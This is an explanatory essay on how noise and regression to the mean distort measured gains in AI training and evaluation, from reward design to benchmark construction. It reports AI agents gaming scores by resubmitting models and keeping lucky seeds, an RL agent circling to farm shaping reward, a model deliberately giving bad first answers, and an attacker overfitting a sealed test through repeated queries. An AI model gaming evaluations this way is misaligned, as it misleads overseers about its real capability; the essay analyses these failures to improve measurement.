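A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. With a baseline of 60, a ceiling of 80 and a result of 70, the large model has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 0.50. If chance error lowers the measured baseline to 56, the model seems to have recovered 14 of 24 points, or 0.58. If the baseline is measured correctly at 60 but the ceiling is measured as 76, the same result becomes 10 of 16 points, or 0.63.

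A low baseline inflates the results of poor methods more than those of good ones. A method that recovered 0.23 of the gap from 60 to 80 would appear to recover 0.36 if the baseline were 56, while one that recovered 0.97 would still appear to recover about 0.97. A very high fraction is therefore unlikely to result from an unlucky baseline, but a lucky follow-up measurement may have raised it.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of judging which chat replies people prefer. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, according to the technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many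 random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements of training), kept the best-scoring model, and used it to train the next generation.

Picking favourable seeds inflates the follow-up, not the baseline, and repeating the measurement with new seeds would reveal the inflation. Testing on new tasks is a stricter check. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, so its success on chat replies was not just luck, though Wen and colleagues allowed some of its settings to be adjusted for the new tasks. The second method they tried recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise.

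In a later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar score for agents that tried to make small models less prone to faults such as deception. The baseline was the untrained model's score and the ceiling was a perfect one. For each fault, they took the geometric mean of the shares from three to five tests, and a method had to beat the baseline on every test to score above zero. Luck in the baseline is therefore especially important for a method that has no effect on one of the tests, because a baseline that is too low by chance would give it some credit there and one that is too high would reduce its whole score to zero.

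Chen and colleagues classed 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without such resubmissions, the best of about 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high.

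## Rewarding each step of progress

AI developers test a model many times during training, and some reward each improvement over the previous score. Whether noise adds up over these steps depends mainly on what happens when the score falls.

Suppose a model scores 60, 64, 58, 65 and 61 on five successive tests. A signed reward equals the measured change, and is negative when the score falls, so the model gets +4, −6, +7 and −4. These add up to 1, which is the last score minus the first. The result is always the same because every score in between counts twice, once as a follow-up with a plus sign and once as a baseline with a minus sign. For scores s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T:

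(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_T₋₁) = s_T − s₀

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A clipped reward, which equals the change when it is positive and zero otherwise, does not telescope. It would give the same model 4 + 7 = 11 points for a net rise of one point. A third rule rewards only the amount by which a score beats the best so far. It would give 4 points for the 64 and 1 for the 65, so the total is the best score minus the first.

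Suppose a model makes no progress over 100 steps, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The signed rewards add up to zero on average, and their total has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ however long training lasts, because the noise in all but the first and last scores cancels. Rewards for new records total about 2.5σ on average, because the highest of 101 scores tends to lie that far above the mean. Clipped rewards count gains but ignore losses, so they average 0.56σ per step, or about 56σ in total.

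| Steps | Signed rewards | New records only | Clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.6σ | 5.6σ |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5σ | 56σ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.2σ | 564σ |

If σ is 2 points on a test marked out of 100, the clipped rewards for 100 steps with no real progress total about 113 points, more than the whole scale. The clipped total also responds weakly to real progress. If the model's true level rose steadily by 10σ over the 100 steps, the signed rewards would total 10σ on average and the rewards for record scores about 11σ, but the clipped total would rise only from 56σ to 62σ.

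Signed rewards do not fully remove regression to the mean. If training starts just after an unusually low score, the total reward includes the recovery from that score, but only once.

### Getting worse and recovering for pay

Clipped rewards can reward an agent that makes no net progress, even if the test is perfectly accurate. An agent that alternates between true levels of 60 and 50, perhaps because it keeps forgetting and relearning something, gets 10 points for each recovery and loses nothing for each fall. After 100 steps it has 500 points and is back where it started. Signed rewards would total zero, as would rewards given only for new records.

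Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards for the half of each lap that took it closer to the goal and receiving no penalty for the other half.

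Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a few positions on the way to a goal. Every move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move toward the goal. A bicycle that moves forward and then back gains 2 points and loses 1, so it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

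Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its "potential", which might be higher for positions nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is how much a point received one step later is worth to the agent now. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential, positive for a rise and negative for a fall. In Klassen's example, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward earned, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

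Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best. From any state s, the discounted bonuses along every route add up to −Φ(s), provided that the potential at the end adds nothing to the sum. Every action available in that state therefore loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. They also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

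Without the discount factor in the bonus, an agent could gain from the timing. If γ is 0.9 and the bonus is just the difference in potential, a rise of 10 adds 10 points now, while an equal fall on the next step subtracts only 9 after discounting. The school facing a ratcheting target gained in the same way by getting its money a year early.

Language models can also learn to give bad first answers. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on finding parts of objects in images, describes a model that gives a first answer and then a final one, each scored by how much the area it marks overlaps with the correct area. The improvement reward is clipped so that the model is rewarded only for the amount by which its final answer beats both the first answer and a standard set by a strong outside system. When the researchers removed the outside standard,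 the overlap of the first answers fell towards zero, because a very bad first answer left the most room for improvement.

A signed reward alone would not have prevented this, because the model's own first answer set the baseline and there was no penalty for a low one. The researchers also reward the first answer directly. If the first answer earns its own score and the revision earns the signed change, the two rewards add up to the final score, so the model gains nothing from a bad first answer. But this amounts to rewarding only the final score, which improvement rewards were designed to avoid.

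Even when the rewards cancel, they may affect training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of an answer with two tokens (pieces of text), where the first gets a credit of +1 and the second −1. The total is zero, but an algorithm that applies each credit to its own token will still make the first more likely and the second less likely. The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns which behaviour is best in the end, and the rewards may still affect how a training algorithm gets there.

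### A sealed test

To reward an AI system for becoming more capable, a developer has to measure its ability with a test. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) ask how far the total reward can exceed the true improvement. They build on an old proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an agent whenever it gets better at predicting what it observes.

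The agent can train on any other data, but its reward depends on a fixed test whose items it cannot choose, alter or train on. It can learn about those items only through the scores that the developer releases. Each score is a loss, which measures how badly the agent predicts the answers. The reward at each step is the previous loss minus the new one, so it is negative when the loss rises. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate losses cancel, leaving the first loss minus the last. If the test measured the loss exactly, this total would equal the true improvement.

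A real test has a limited number of items, which may happen to suit some models better than others. Mittal and Gupta write Δ for the largest gap between measured loss and true loss for any model that the agent could become. The true loss is the average over all the items that the test might have contained. The first model can look at most Δ worse than it is, and the last at most Δ better. The scores in between cancel, so:

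total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The allowance is the same after a million steps as after ten. Δ has to cover the worst-case error, not just a typical one, because an agent that tries many versions of itself will tend to settle on one whose test score is too high.

If the agent can become any of N models and the loss lies between 0 and R, then for a random test of n items, with probability 1 − p:

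Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/p) / 2n)

With 1,000 possible models, a maximum loss of 4.6, a test of 512 items and p at 5%, the allowance of 2Δ is at most 0.94. A million possible models would raise it only to 1.20, but halving it would take four times as many items. In an experiment with finite sets of models, the measured deviation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, as the formula predicts, though the formula overestimated its size.

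Mittal and Gupta also violated the theorem's conditions one at a time. To test clipped rewards, they moved a model back and forth between states. On average over 20 runs, the model's loss ended slightly worse than it started. The signed rewards correctly totaled −0.07, but the clipped rewards totaled +1.42.

In another experiment, the reward depended on the agent's loss on data it selected itself. The apparent progress was 29 to 30, about 40 times the 0.72 to 0.74 measured on the sealed test. Because the data changed from step to step, the follow-up score at one step was not the baseline for the next, so the middle terms of the sum no longer cancelled.

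In the third experiment, a model trained directly on a test of 24 items. Its rewards showed an improvement of 2.39, but on fresh items it got worse by 1.50. The inequality still holds here, but it is useless because a model that can memorise the test may have a low measured loss and a high true loss, which makes Δ very large.

An agent can overfit a test without seeing its items. Mittal and Gupta let an attacker submit 8,000 queries to a test of 200 items and see only the scores. The attacker's apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice the calculated allowance of 1.64, in all 20 runs. The attack failed in every run when the test had at least 3,200 items. Rounding the released scores also stopped it. Scoring each query on a fresh sample of items reduced the excess to 1.37, which was below the allowance but still large.

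The guarantee is therefore weakest for the systems people most want to apply it to. Large neural networks can memorise a great deal, and Mittal and Gupta accept that the bound is uninformative once the agent could memorise the test. When a self-improving system reuses the same selection set, each score also reveals information about that set.

A sealed test can also measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a test with a time limit and an agent that can solve 20 tasks at first, but all too slowly to count. If each update lets it solve one of them in time but makes it lose another completely, then after ten updates its measured score has risen from 0 to 10 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The example involves no noise, and the signed rewards add up to the rise in the measured score. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the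 evaluation with a longer time limit.

### Training on the tasks that improve fastest

A developer who trains a model on many tasks may want to spend most of the training time on the tasks the model is learning fastest. The schedule then depends on measured improvement, and noisy scores can make it look like the model is learning a task when it isn't.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which a "Teacher" program picks tasks for a "Student" model to train on. The Teacher's reward is the change in the Student's score since it last practised the chosen task. These rewards can be negative, and for each task they add up to the last score minus the first. But a model that stops practising a task may forget it, so the Teacher chooses tasks by the absolute size of the trend in their scores, giving a falling score the same priority as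 one rising equally fast. Using the absolute size improved almost every version of the method when the Student was learning to add long numbers.

With absolute values, noise no longer cancels. If the Student has not changed between two scores, their absolute difference averages 1.13σ, twice the clipped reward. When there is no real progress on several tasks, the one with the noisiest scores will tend to get the most training, just as small schools took most of the prizes for improvement. This wastes training time, but the schedule itself does not inflate estimates of the finished model's performance.

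Matiisen and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting a straight line through several recent scores and using its slope. With equally spaced scores, the noise in the slope is 1.41σ per step for two scores, 0.45σ for four and 0.05σ for sixteen. A longer window makes the slope steadier but slower to drop when scores on a task stop improving.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes another way noise can look like learning. One of the paper's measures, prediction gain, is the fall in a model's loss on a batch of examples after it trains on that batch. The loss will usually fall even if the model has only adjusted to the peculiarities of those examples. The paper shows that, for small training steps, prediction gain is on average the true progress plus a term for how much the training signal varies between examples. If a model makes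 equal true progress on two tasks, prediction gain will therefore be higher on average for the task with the more variable training signal.

Measuring the gain on a second batch from the same task removes this bias but makes the estimate noisier. In practice, the biased measure clearly beat sampling tasks uniformly on a set of 20 question-answering tasks, while the unbiased measure had a smaller advantage. Graves and colleagues also found uniform sampling a "surprisingly strong benchmark", and Matiisen and colleagues found it strong in some of their tests.

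Mittal and Gupta also tried using their sealed-test reward to guide training. They gave a model 24 kinds of grid puzzle that it could learn and 8 that were pure noise. A schedule that rewarded prediction errors drew 50% of its samples from the noise, because a model always makes errors on random data. With the sealed-test reward the share was 22%, because a model that already predicts random data as well as possible cannot improve. But sampling every kind equally would draw only 25% from the noise, and the sealed-test reward was only slightly more accurate, at 38.7% compared with 37.6%. Another curiosity-based method drew just 18% from the noise and still did worse than equal sampling, so avoiding noise is not enough to make a good schedule.

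### Choosing problems for language models

Many developers of language models now choose training problems by the model's current success rate rather than by how much that rate has changed. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that problems of intermediate difficulty give the clearest training signal, because a model learns little from answers that are all right or all wrong. *VeriGraph*, a 2026 paper on data-analysis agents, keeps problems that a model solves in 10% to 80% of eight attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) drops programming tasks that a model solves in all or none of 3 to 12 attempts.

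A success rate contains the noise of only one measurement, but it can still be misleading when it comes from a few attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. When it does, the problem will probably look harder the next time the model tries it. Old results are even less reliable. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects problems by their past results and then checks them against the current model. Most of the problems that failed this check were fairly easy. The model may have improved since the earlier attempts, or it may have been unlucky in them.

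"Baseline" has another meaning in this kind of training. In GRPO, a common policy-gradient method (one that makes well-rewarded answers more likely), a model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, called the baseline, from each answer's reward. This average comes from the same model at the same point in training, not from an earlier measurement, and the differences above and below it cancel out. Luck may favour one answer over another, but subtracting the average does not by itself make noise look like progress.

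Dividing that difference by the spread of rewards in the group gives an answer's "advantage". *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2025 that favour tasks with large advantages, positive or negative, and objects that a task can have large advantages without the model getting any better at it.

Some recent methods use measured improvement directly. To find tasks that have room to improve and respond to training, *Beyond Solvability* (2026) multiplies each task's clipped gain by one minus its early reward. The product worked better than either factor alone, but bad luck in the early measurement raises both factors. If each reward is the success rate over eight attempts and a model's true rate stays at 50%, noise alone gives the task an average score of about 0.065. A real rise from 50% to 63%, measured exactly, would give about the same score.

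Yu and colleagues instead multiply the average size of a task's advantages by a factor that rises with the slope of its recent rewards, so falling rewards lower the result. They first sample tasks evenly for 50 steps, because acting on the first few results would amplify their noise. On a mixture of maths, programming and logic problems, the combined method scored 0.517 on average, compared with 0.472 for advantages alone and 0.502 for the slope alone.

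The length of the window made a large difference. On the hardest puzzles in another test, a model scored 0.302 when trained with a 16-step window and 0.238 with a 4-step window, below the 0.255 from choosing tasks at random. Part of that loss may come from the advantages, which the method averages over the same window. With a 256-step window, the score was 0.240 because the schedule was based on progress that had long since stopped.

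## Retesting AI models on the problems they failed

Rerunning a modified program only on the problems where the old version did badly saves time, but it can make the change look more effective than it is. *Regression Effects* (Cohen, 1995), part of a textbook on experiments in AI, illustrates this with an imaginary Dr. X, who runs a program on 100 test problems and then modifies it. He wants a hard test and wants to avoid another 100 runs, so he tries the new version on the ten problems with the lowest scores, which range from 0 to 6. He is delighted to see the scores go up.

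Cohen would ask him only whether chance plays any role in the scores. If it does, the original program would probably have done better on a retest of those ten problems too.

One of Dr. X's mistakes was to use problems whose scores could not fall. If zero is the lowest possible score, a program that scored zero cannot do worse on a rerun, but it may do better by luck. Its average score over repeated runs of that problem must therefore be above zero, regardless of how it does on the other 99 problems.

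Dr. X also chose the problems because their scores were low, so regression to the mean would raise the scores on a rerun even if the scale had no minimum. If he reran the original program on its ten best problems instead, the program would seem to get worse.

Dr. X could have avoided this bias and still kept his costs down. Cohen suggests ranking all 100 problems by their first scores and retesting every tenth one, so that the sample includes both good and bad baseline scores. Ten problems is still a very small sample, and Cohen advises caution about a barely significant difference between samples as unequal as 10 and 100.

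### How many failed problems an unchanged model will solve

Many AI benchmarks mark each answer either right or wrong. A failed problem already has the lowest possible score, so on a retest its score can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and that p differs between problems. If the model tries again, without any change, the problems it has just failed, then on average:

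share of failed problems solved on the retest = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

E is the average over all problems on the test. The top of the fraction is the share of all problems that the model fails the first time and solves the second. The bottom is the share that it fails the first time.

If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy problems on any attempt and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones, it will fail about 50 easy problems and 450 hard ones on the first test. When it retries those 500 failed problems, it will solve about 45 from each group, or 18% in total. If the chances of solving the problems are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it will solve about one third of the problems it failed. The expected share is zero only if the model always solves or always fails each problem.

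This is the earlier rule for regression, (1 − ρ)d, applied to pass/fail scores. In the 18% example the average score is 0.5, so a failed problem, which scores 0, is 0.5 below average. Single scores have a variance of 0.25, of which differences in p account for 0.16. The reliability is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, the same as for the imaginary schools, and the expected gain is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18.

On a retest of all 1,000 problems, the model would also fail about 90 of the 500 it had solved the first time, and its total score would not change. A researcher who retests only the failures would see the roughly 90 gains but not the losses.

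Requiring several failures in a row reduces the effect but may not remove it. If p is spread evenly, a model that has failed a problem n times has a 1/(n + 2) chance of solving it next time, which is one in six after four failures and one in twelve after ten. In the other example, the chance never falls below 10%, because the hard problems have p = 0.1. A researcher who records those problems as unsolvable will see a 10% gain on them however many failures came first.

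### Why a model's answers vary between runs

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and, unless the temperature is zero, picks one at random. One different token early on can lead to a different solution.

Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same question often gets different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds up numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can change the last few digits. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks.

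Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Phantom Gains* by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same 200 maths problems twice at a temperature of zero. When 64 requests ran at a time, 16 results changed between right and wrong, compared with only 4 when requests ran one at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the variation. The researchers could not remove the rest from their side, and it may have come from other customers' requests on the same servers.

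In one geometry problem, two of the model's responses were identical for the first 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence. One reached the correct answer of 180 degrees and the other reached 120.

A single answer at temperature zero can also be a poor measure of how well the model can solve a problem. On one number theory problem, the answer changed from right to wrong, although the model solved it in 89.8% of 128 random attempts both times. On an algebra problem, the answer changed from wrong to right while the success rate over random attempts fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

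Xu and colleagues got much steadier results by measuring each problem's success rate over 128 attempts and counting the problem as changed only if that rate moved above 59% or below 41%. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, 18.9% of single-answer results changed between two runs of the same model, compared with 0.8% under this rule.

Grading can add more noise. When a response contains no clear final answer, some graders use the last number in it. Xu and colleagues call this fallback "close to a coin flip" for unfinished reasoning, and found that it supplied 78% of the answers in one of their pilot runs. A grader that is always too strict distorts a comparison less, because it lowers the scores before and after training by similar amounts.

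### An untrained model that solved seven new problems

The study mainly tested whether a model can learn to solve new problems by training on its own answers. Researchers often count a problem as new if the original model failed it on all of many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. Like Dr. X, they are looking for improvement on problems they chose because the first result was bad.

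Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways. In STaR, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the known correct answer. In another method, it answered each problem eight times and trained on the solutions that agreed with its most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A third method used agreement with the most common answer as the reward for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also used distillation, training the model on correct solutions written by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The training problems did not overlap with the test problems.

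The experiment also included a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the model that went through the same evaluation as the trained ones. The test had 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American maths competition, and the model tried each one 128 times per evaluation. In its first evaluation, the frozen model failed 25 of the problems on all 128 attempts. In its second, it solved 7 of those 25, or 28%, without any training. It solved each of the seven on exactly one of its 128 attempts.

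Even 128 failed attempts do not show that a model cannot solve a problem. If the model has a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. It then has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128 attempts, and the usual count would record that success as a new ability.

The researchers evaluated the untrained model 11 times, once at the start of each training run. Using each evaluation as the baseline and each of the others as the follow-up gave 110 comparisons. In these, the untrained model "newly solved" 17.6% of the problems it had failed at baseline, with individual comparisons ranging from zero to 36.4%. STaR and the majority-vote method, which the researchers ran three times, scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, so this measure could not distinguish them from no training. Distillation scored between 54.5% and 66.7%, well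 above the untrained model's highest score.

### Why a stricter threshold did not work

One remedy is to require at least two correct answers in 128. Over all 110 comparisons, the false-gain rate was 5.8% with this threshold, 2.3% with a threshold of three and 0.3% with a threshold of five. In the worst comparison, the rate with a threshold of two was 13.6%. A researcher with only the comparison in which the frozen model had seven apparent gains might conclude that a threshold of two reduced the rate to zero, because it would remove all seven.

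One majority-vote run, which trained on the test problems themselves, newly solved 1 of 21 problems (4.8%) under the two-answer rule. That is slightly less than the untrained model achieved on average, though it would look like a small real gain to anyone who assumed that the false-gain rate was zero.

A high enough threshold can make false gains rare, but it also discards small real ones. The right threshold depends on the test and the number of attempts, and finding the right one takes many evaluations of the untrained model. With four evaluations, the estimated false-gain rate for the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers used. With nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the estimate from all eleven.

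Xu and colleagues also tried to calculate the rate without a frozen control. For k attempts at baseline, k at follow-up and a threshold of m correct answers, the pass/fail formula becomes:

share newly solved = E[(1 − p)ᵏ × P(at least m correct in k)] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

If k and m are both 1, this is the earlier formula. For the two-answer rule it gave 4.4%, below the measured 5.8%. One reason is that it used the observed success rates as values of p, so it assigned zero probability of later success to any problem the model had never solved.

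### The pooled-baseline test

The researchers then stopped using thresholds and combined all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they calculated how likely the trained model's number of correct answers would be if its success rate had not risen. They also adjusted for testing 60 problems at once, because a few would otherwise seem to improve by chance.

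Pooling the untrained model's eleven evaluations makes the baseline less noisy, so the test can detect smaller gains. If the untrained model has never solved a problem, a trained model needs seven correct answers in 128 to show an improvement over a single evaluation, but only two to show an improvement over all eleven combined.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as the follow-up. They found no improvement in any of the 11 cases. That is encouraging, but with only 11 cases, the true rate of false gains could still be as high as 24% of evaluations.

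This table shows how many problems improved significantly after each kind of training, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts. It includes all three runs of majority-vote training and of distillation. The researchers also ran the version that used the vote as a reward three times, but each time the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in most of its answers. Of these runs, the table includes only the one that completed all its training, and that run's counts may be too low because unfinished answers count as wrong.

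| Training | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote as a reward | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| None (frozen control) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-training mostly helped with problems the model could already solve sometimes. Of the 22 problems it had almost never solved, each self-training run in the table improved at most two, while distillation improved 8 to 11. Distillation also raised the average score much more, by 13 to 16 points, but a statistical model showed this did not fully explain its advantage on the hardest problems.

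The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. With all runs counted together, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that distillation gave the model entirely new abilities. They write that no self-training run got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of the ten, but this conflicts with their own table, where each of the two detections would have required at least two correct answers.

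Even the gains on easier problems were unreliable. The three majority-vote runs differed only in their random seeds, but the first improved results on 19 problems and the other two on only 4 each. The average score changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

### Real gains and real losses

Xu and colleagues measured losses on the 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, because a model cannot get much worse at problems it rarely solves. Evaluated as many times as the trained models, the frozen model typically seemed to gain about 10 problems and lose 8. STaR gained 149 and lost 106, while majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. More than half of these losses were larger than any change in the frozen model's success rate over 20 comparisons. STaR's average score rose by 5.6 points, so the average alone would not have revealed the losses.

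The researchers had also chosen these problems by their scores, but they avoided Dr. X's mistake. They first gave the model eight attempts at each of 10,999 problems and chose from those with success rates between 25% and 75%. Some very easy and very hard problems got in by chance. They then gave the model 128 new attempts at each chosen problem and used only these results as the baseline. The regression had already happened by then, so nobody could mistake it for an effect of training.

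A frozen control does not catch every error. After distillation, the model wrote longer answers, and the share cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round of training. By the end, it seemed to have lost the ability to solve 177 of the medium-difficulty problems. Accuracy on the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although those problems may have been easier. The frozen model's answers did not get longer, so retesting it could not reveal this effect.

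Small safety tests were also misleading. In a test with ten harmful requests, STaR appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by ten points. Three repeats with 50 requests put the drop at between 0.5 and 5 points. For majority-vote training, the three repeats gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, even though they tested the same stored models. The second result alone would have looked like a significant loss of safety.

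The study covers only one family of small models and about 270 training updates per run. Training for longer, or having the model generate harder problems for itself, might work better.

### When a new version replaces the old one

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared successive model versions using the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the measurement error. Two pairs of small models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

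These small differences hid many larger ones. By Cacioli's measure, 21% of the questions changed reliably between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions, with almost as many getting worse as better. Cacioli left out the questions that both Llama versions always got right or always got wrong, and sorted the rest by the old version's accuracy. Among questions the old version had answered correctly 20% of the time or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it had answered correctly 80% of the time or more, 105 got worse and none improved.

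Cacioli concludes that regression to the mean, which would produce this pattern, is "real but it is not the whole story". Run-to-run noise would not be expected to affect subjects differently, but Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three.

The percentages are probably too high, because the index uses the same margin of error for easy, medium and hard questions. A change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time, without any change in the model. Some of the paper's counts for the Llama pair are also inconsistent with each other. Still, many of the changes were too large to be noise. Among the questions that Cacioli classed as changed, the median change was nine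 answers in ten for Qwen and five in ten for Llama. Even a change of five would happen by chance at most about 4% of the time.

For the Llama pair, single answers at a temperature of zero showed a change on 329 of the questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that showed a reliable change.

Real differences between two models can produce regression to the mean even if neither model's answers contain any noise. Suppose two chatbots receive the same 1,000 requests and each always fails on the same 100 of its own, but the two sets of failures are unrelated. The newer chatbot will handle about 90 of the older one's 100 failures well, and will fail on about 90 of the requests that the older one handled well. A developer who tested the newer chatbot only on the old failures would think it had fixed 90% of them,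 although it is no better overall. Rerunning the older chatbot would not reveal the mistake, because it would fail all 100 again.

### Test sets built from earlier failures

Test designers often look for questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot measure progress. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions whose selection began this way. Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers.

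Models released before the test still scored above zero on the finished version, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the models' answers and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), repeats the warning and adds that models did better on the multiple-choice questions. These make up 24% of the test and have at least five options each, so blind guessing could give a model up to about 5% overall.

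GPT-5's later score of 25.3% is far too high to explain by guessing. But GPT-5's lead over any model used to filter the questions exaggerates how much better it is in general, because the designers removed questions that the older model could answer. A comparison between two newer models is fairer if neither was used in the filtering or trained on the published questions.

Filtering by failure also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the benchmark and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically unrealistic. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depended on whether the solver assumed one million or ten million cycles. A good model will keep getting such questions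 "wrong" when retested, which lowers the highest score it can legitimately reach.

Some safety tests have a similar design. In its 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for GPT-5, OpenAI said that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, and that it had created a harder test with conversations representative of real use. In the 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI said it had built this kind of test around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates did not represent average use. OpenAI described the tests the same way in the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update to GPT-5.6.

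The effect of regression on such a test depends partly on the baseline. If a developer counts the old model's original bad answers as its score, some of the later improvement will be due to luck. Running the old model again on the finished test removes that part, and both of those later cards give comparison scores from the latest versions of earlier models. The old model is still at a disadvantage, though, because the test was built around its lasting weaknesses.

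In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. If OpenAI chose some of the requests because Sol had handled them badly, Astra would have had an advantage even if it were no safer in general. The size of that advantage would depend on how many requests were chosen this way and how often the two models fail on the same requests, so it cannot be calculated from the scores alone.

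A test built from failures is still a good way to check whether a new model has fixed known faults, which may matter more to a developer than its average performance. A safety test can also reasonably concentrate on difficult requests, because most ordinary conversations carry little risk. But to find out whether the new model is safer overall, the developer must also test it on requests the old one handled well, where any new faults would appear.

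## AI systems that keep changes that score better

Some AI systems improve themselves by trial and error. A language model proposes several changes to the system, for example to its instructions, tools or code. A program then scores each changed version, or candidate, on a selection set, the test items used to decide which change to keep. If the best candidate scores higher than the current version, called the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent, and the model proposes changes to it next.

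Cohen's Dr. X retested only the problems on which his program had done badly, so his baseline was probably low partly by bad luck. In these loops, the main danger is instead a follow-up score that is high by luck. When several versions are tested on the same few items, the highest-scoring version is probably good, but the items probably also happened to suit it. It will tend to score lower on new items, so its measured gain tends to be too large even if the baseline was exactly right.

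### The winner's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described how this problem affects people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. They called it the optimizer's curse, another name for the winner's curse.

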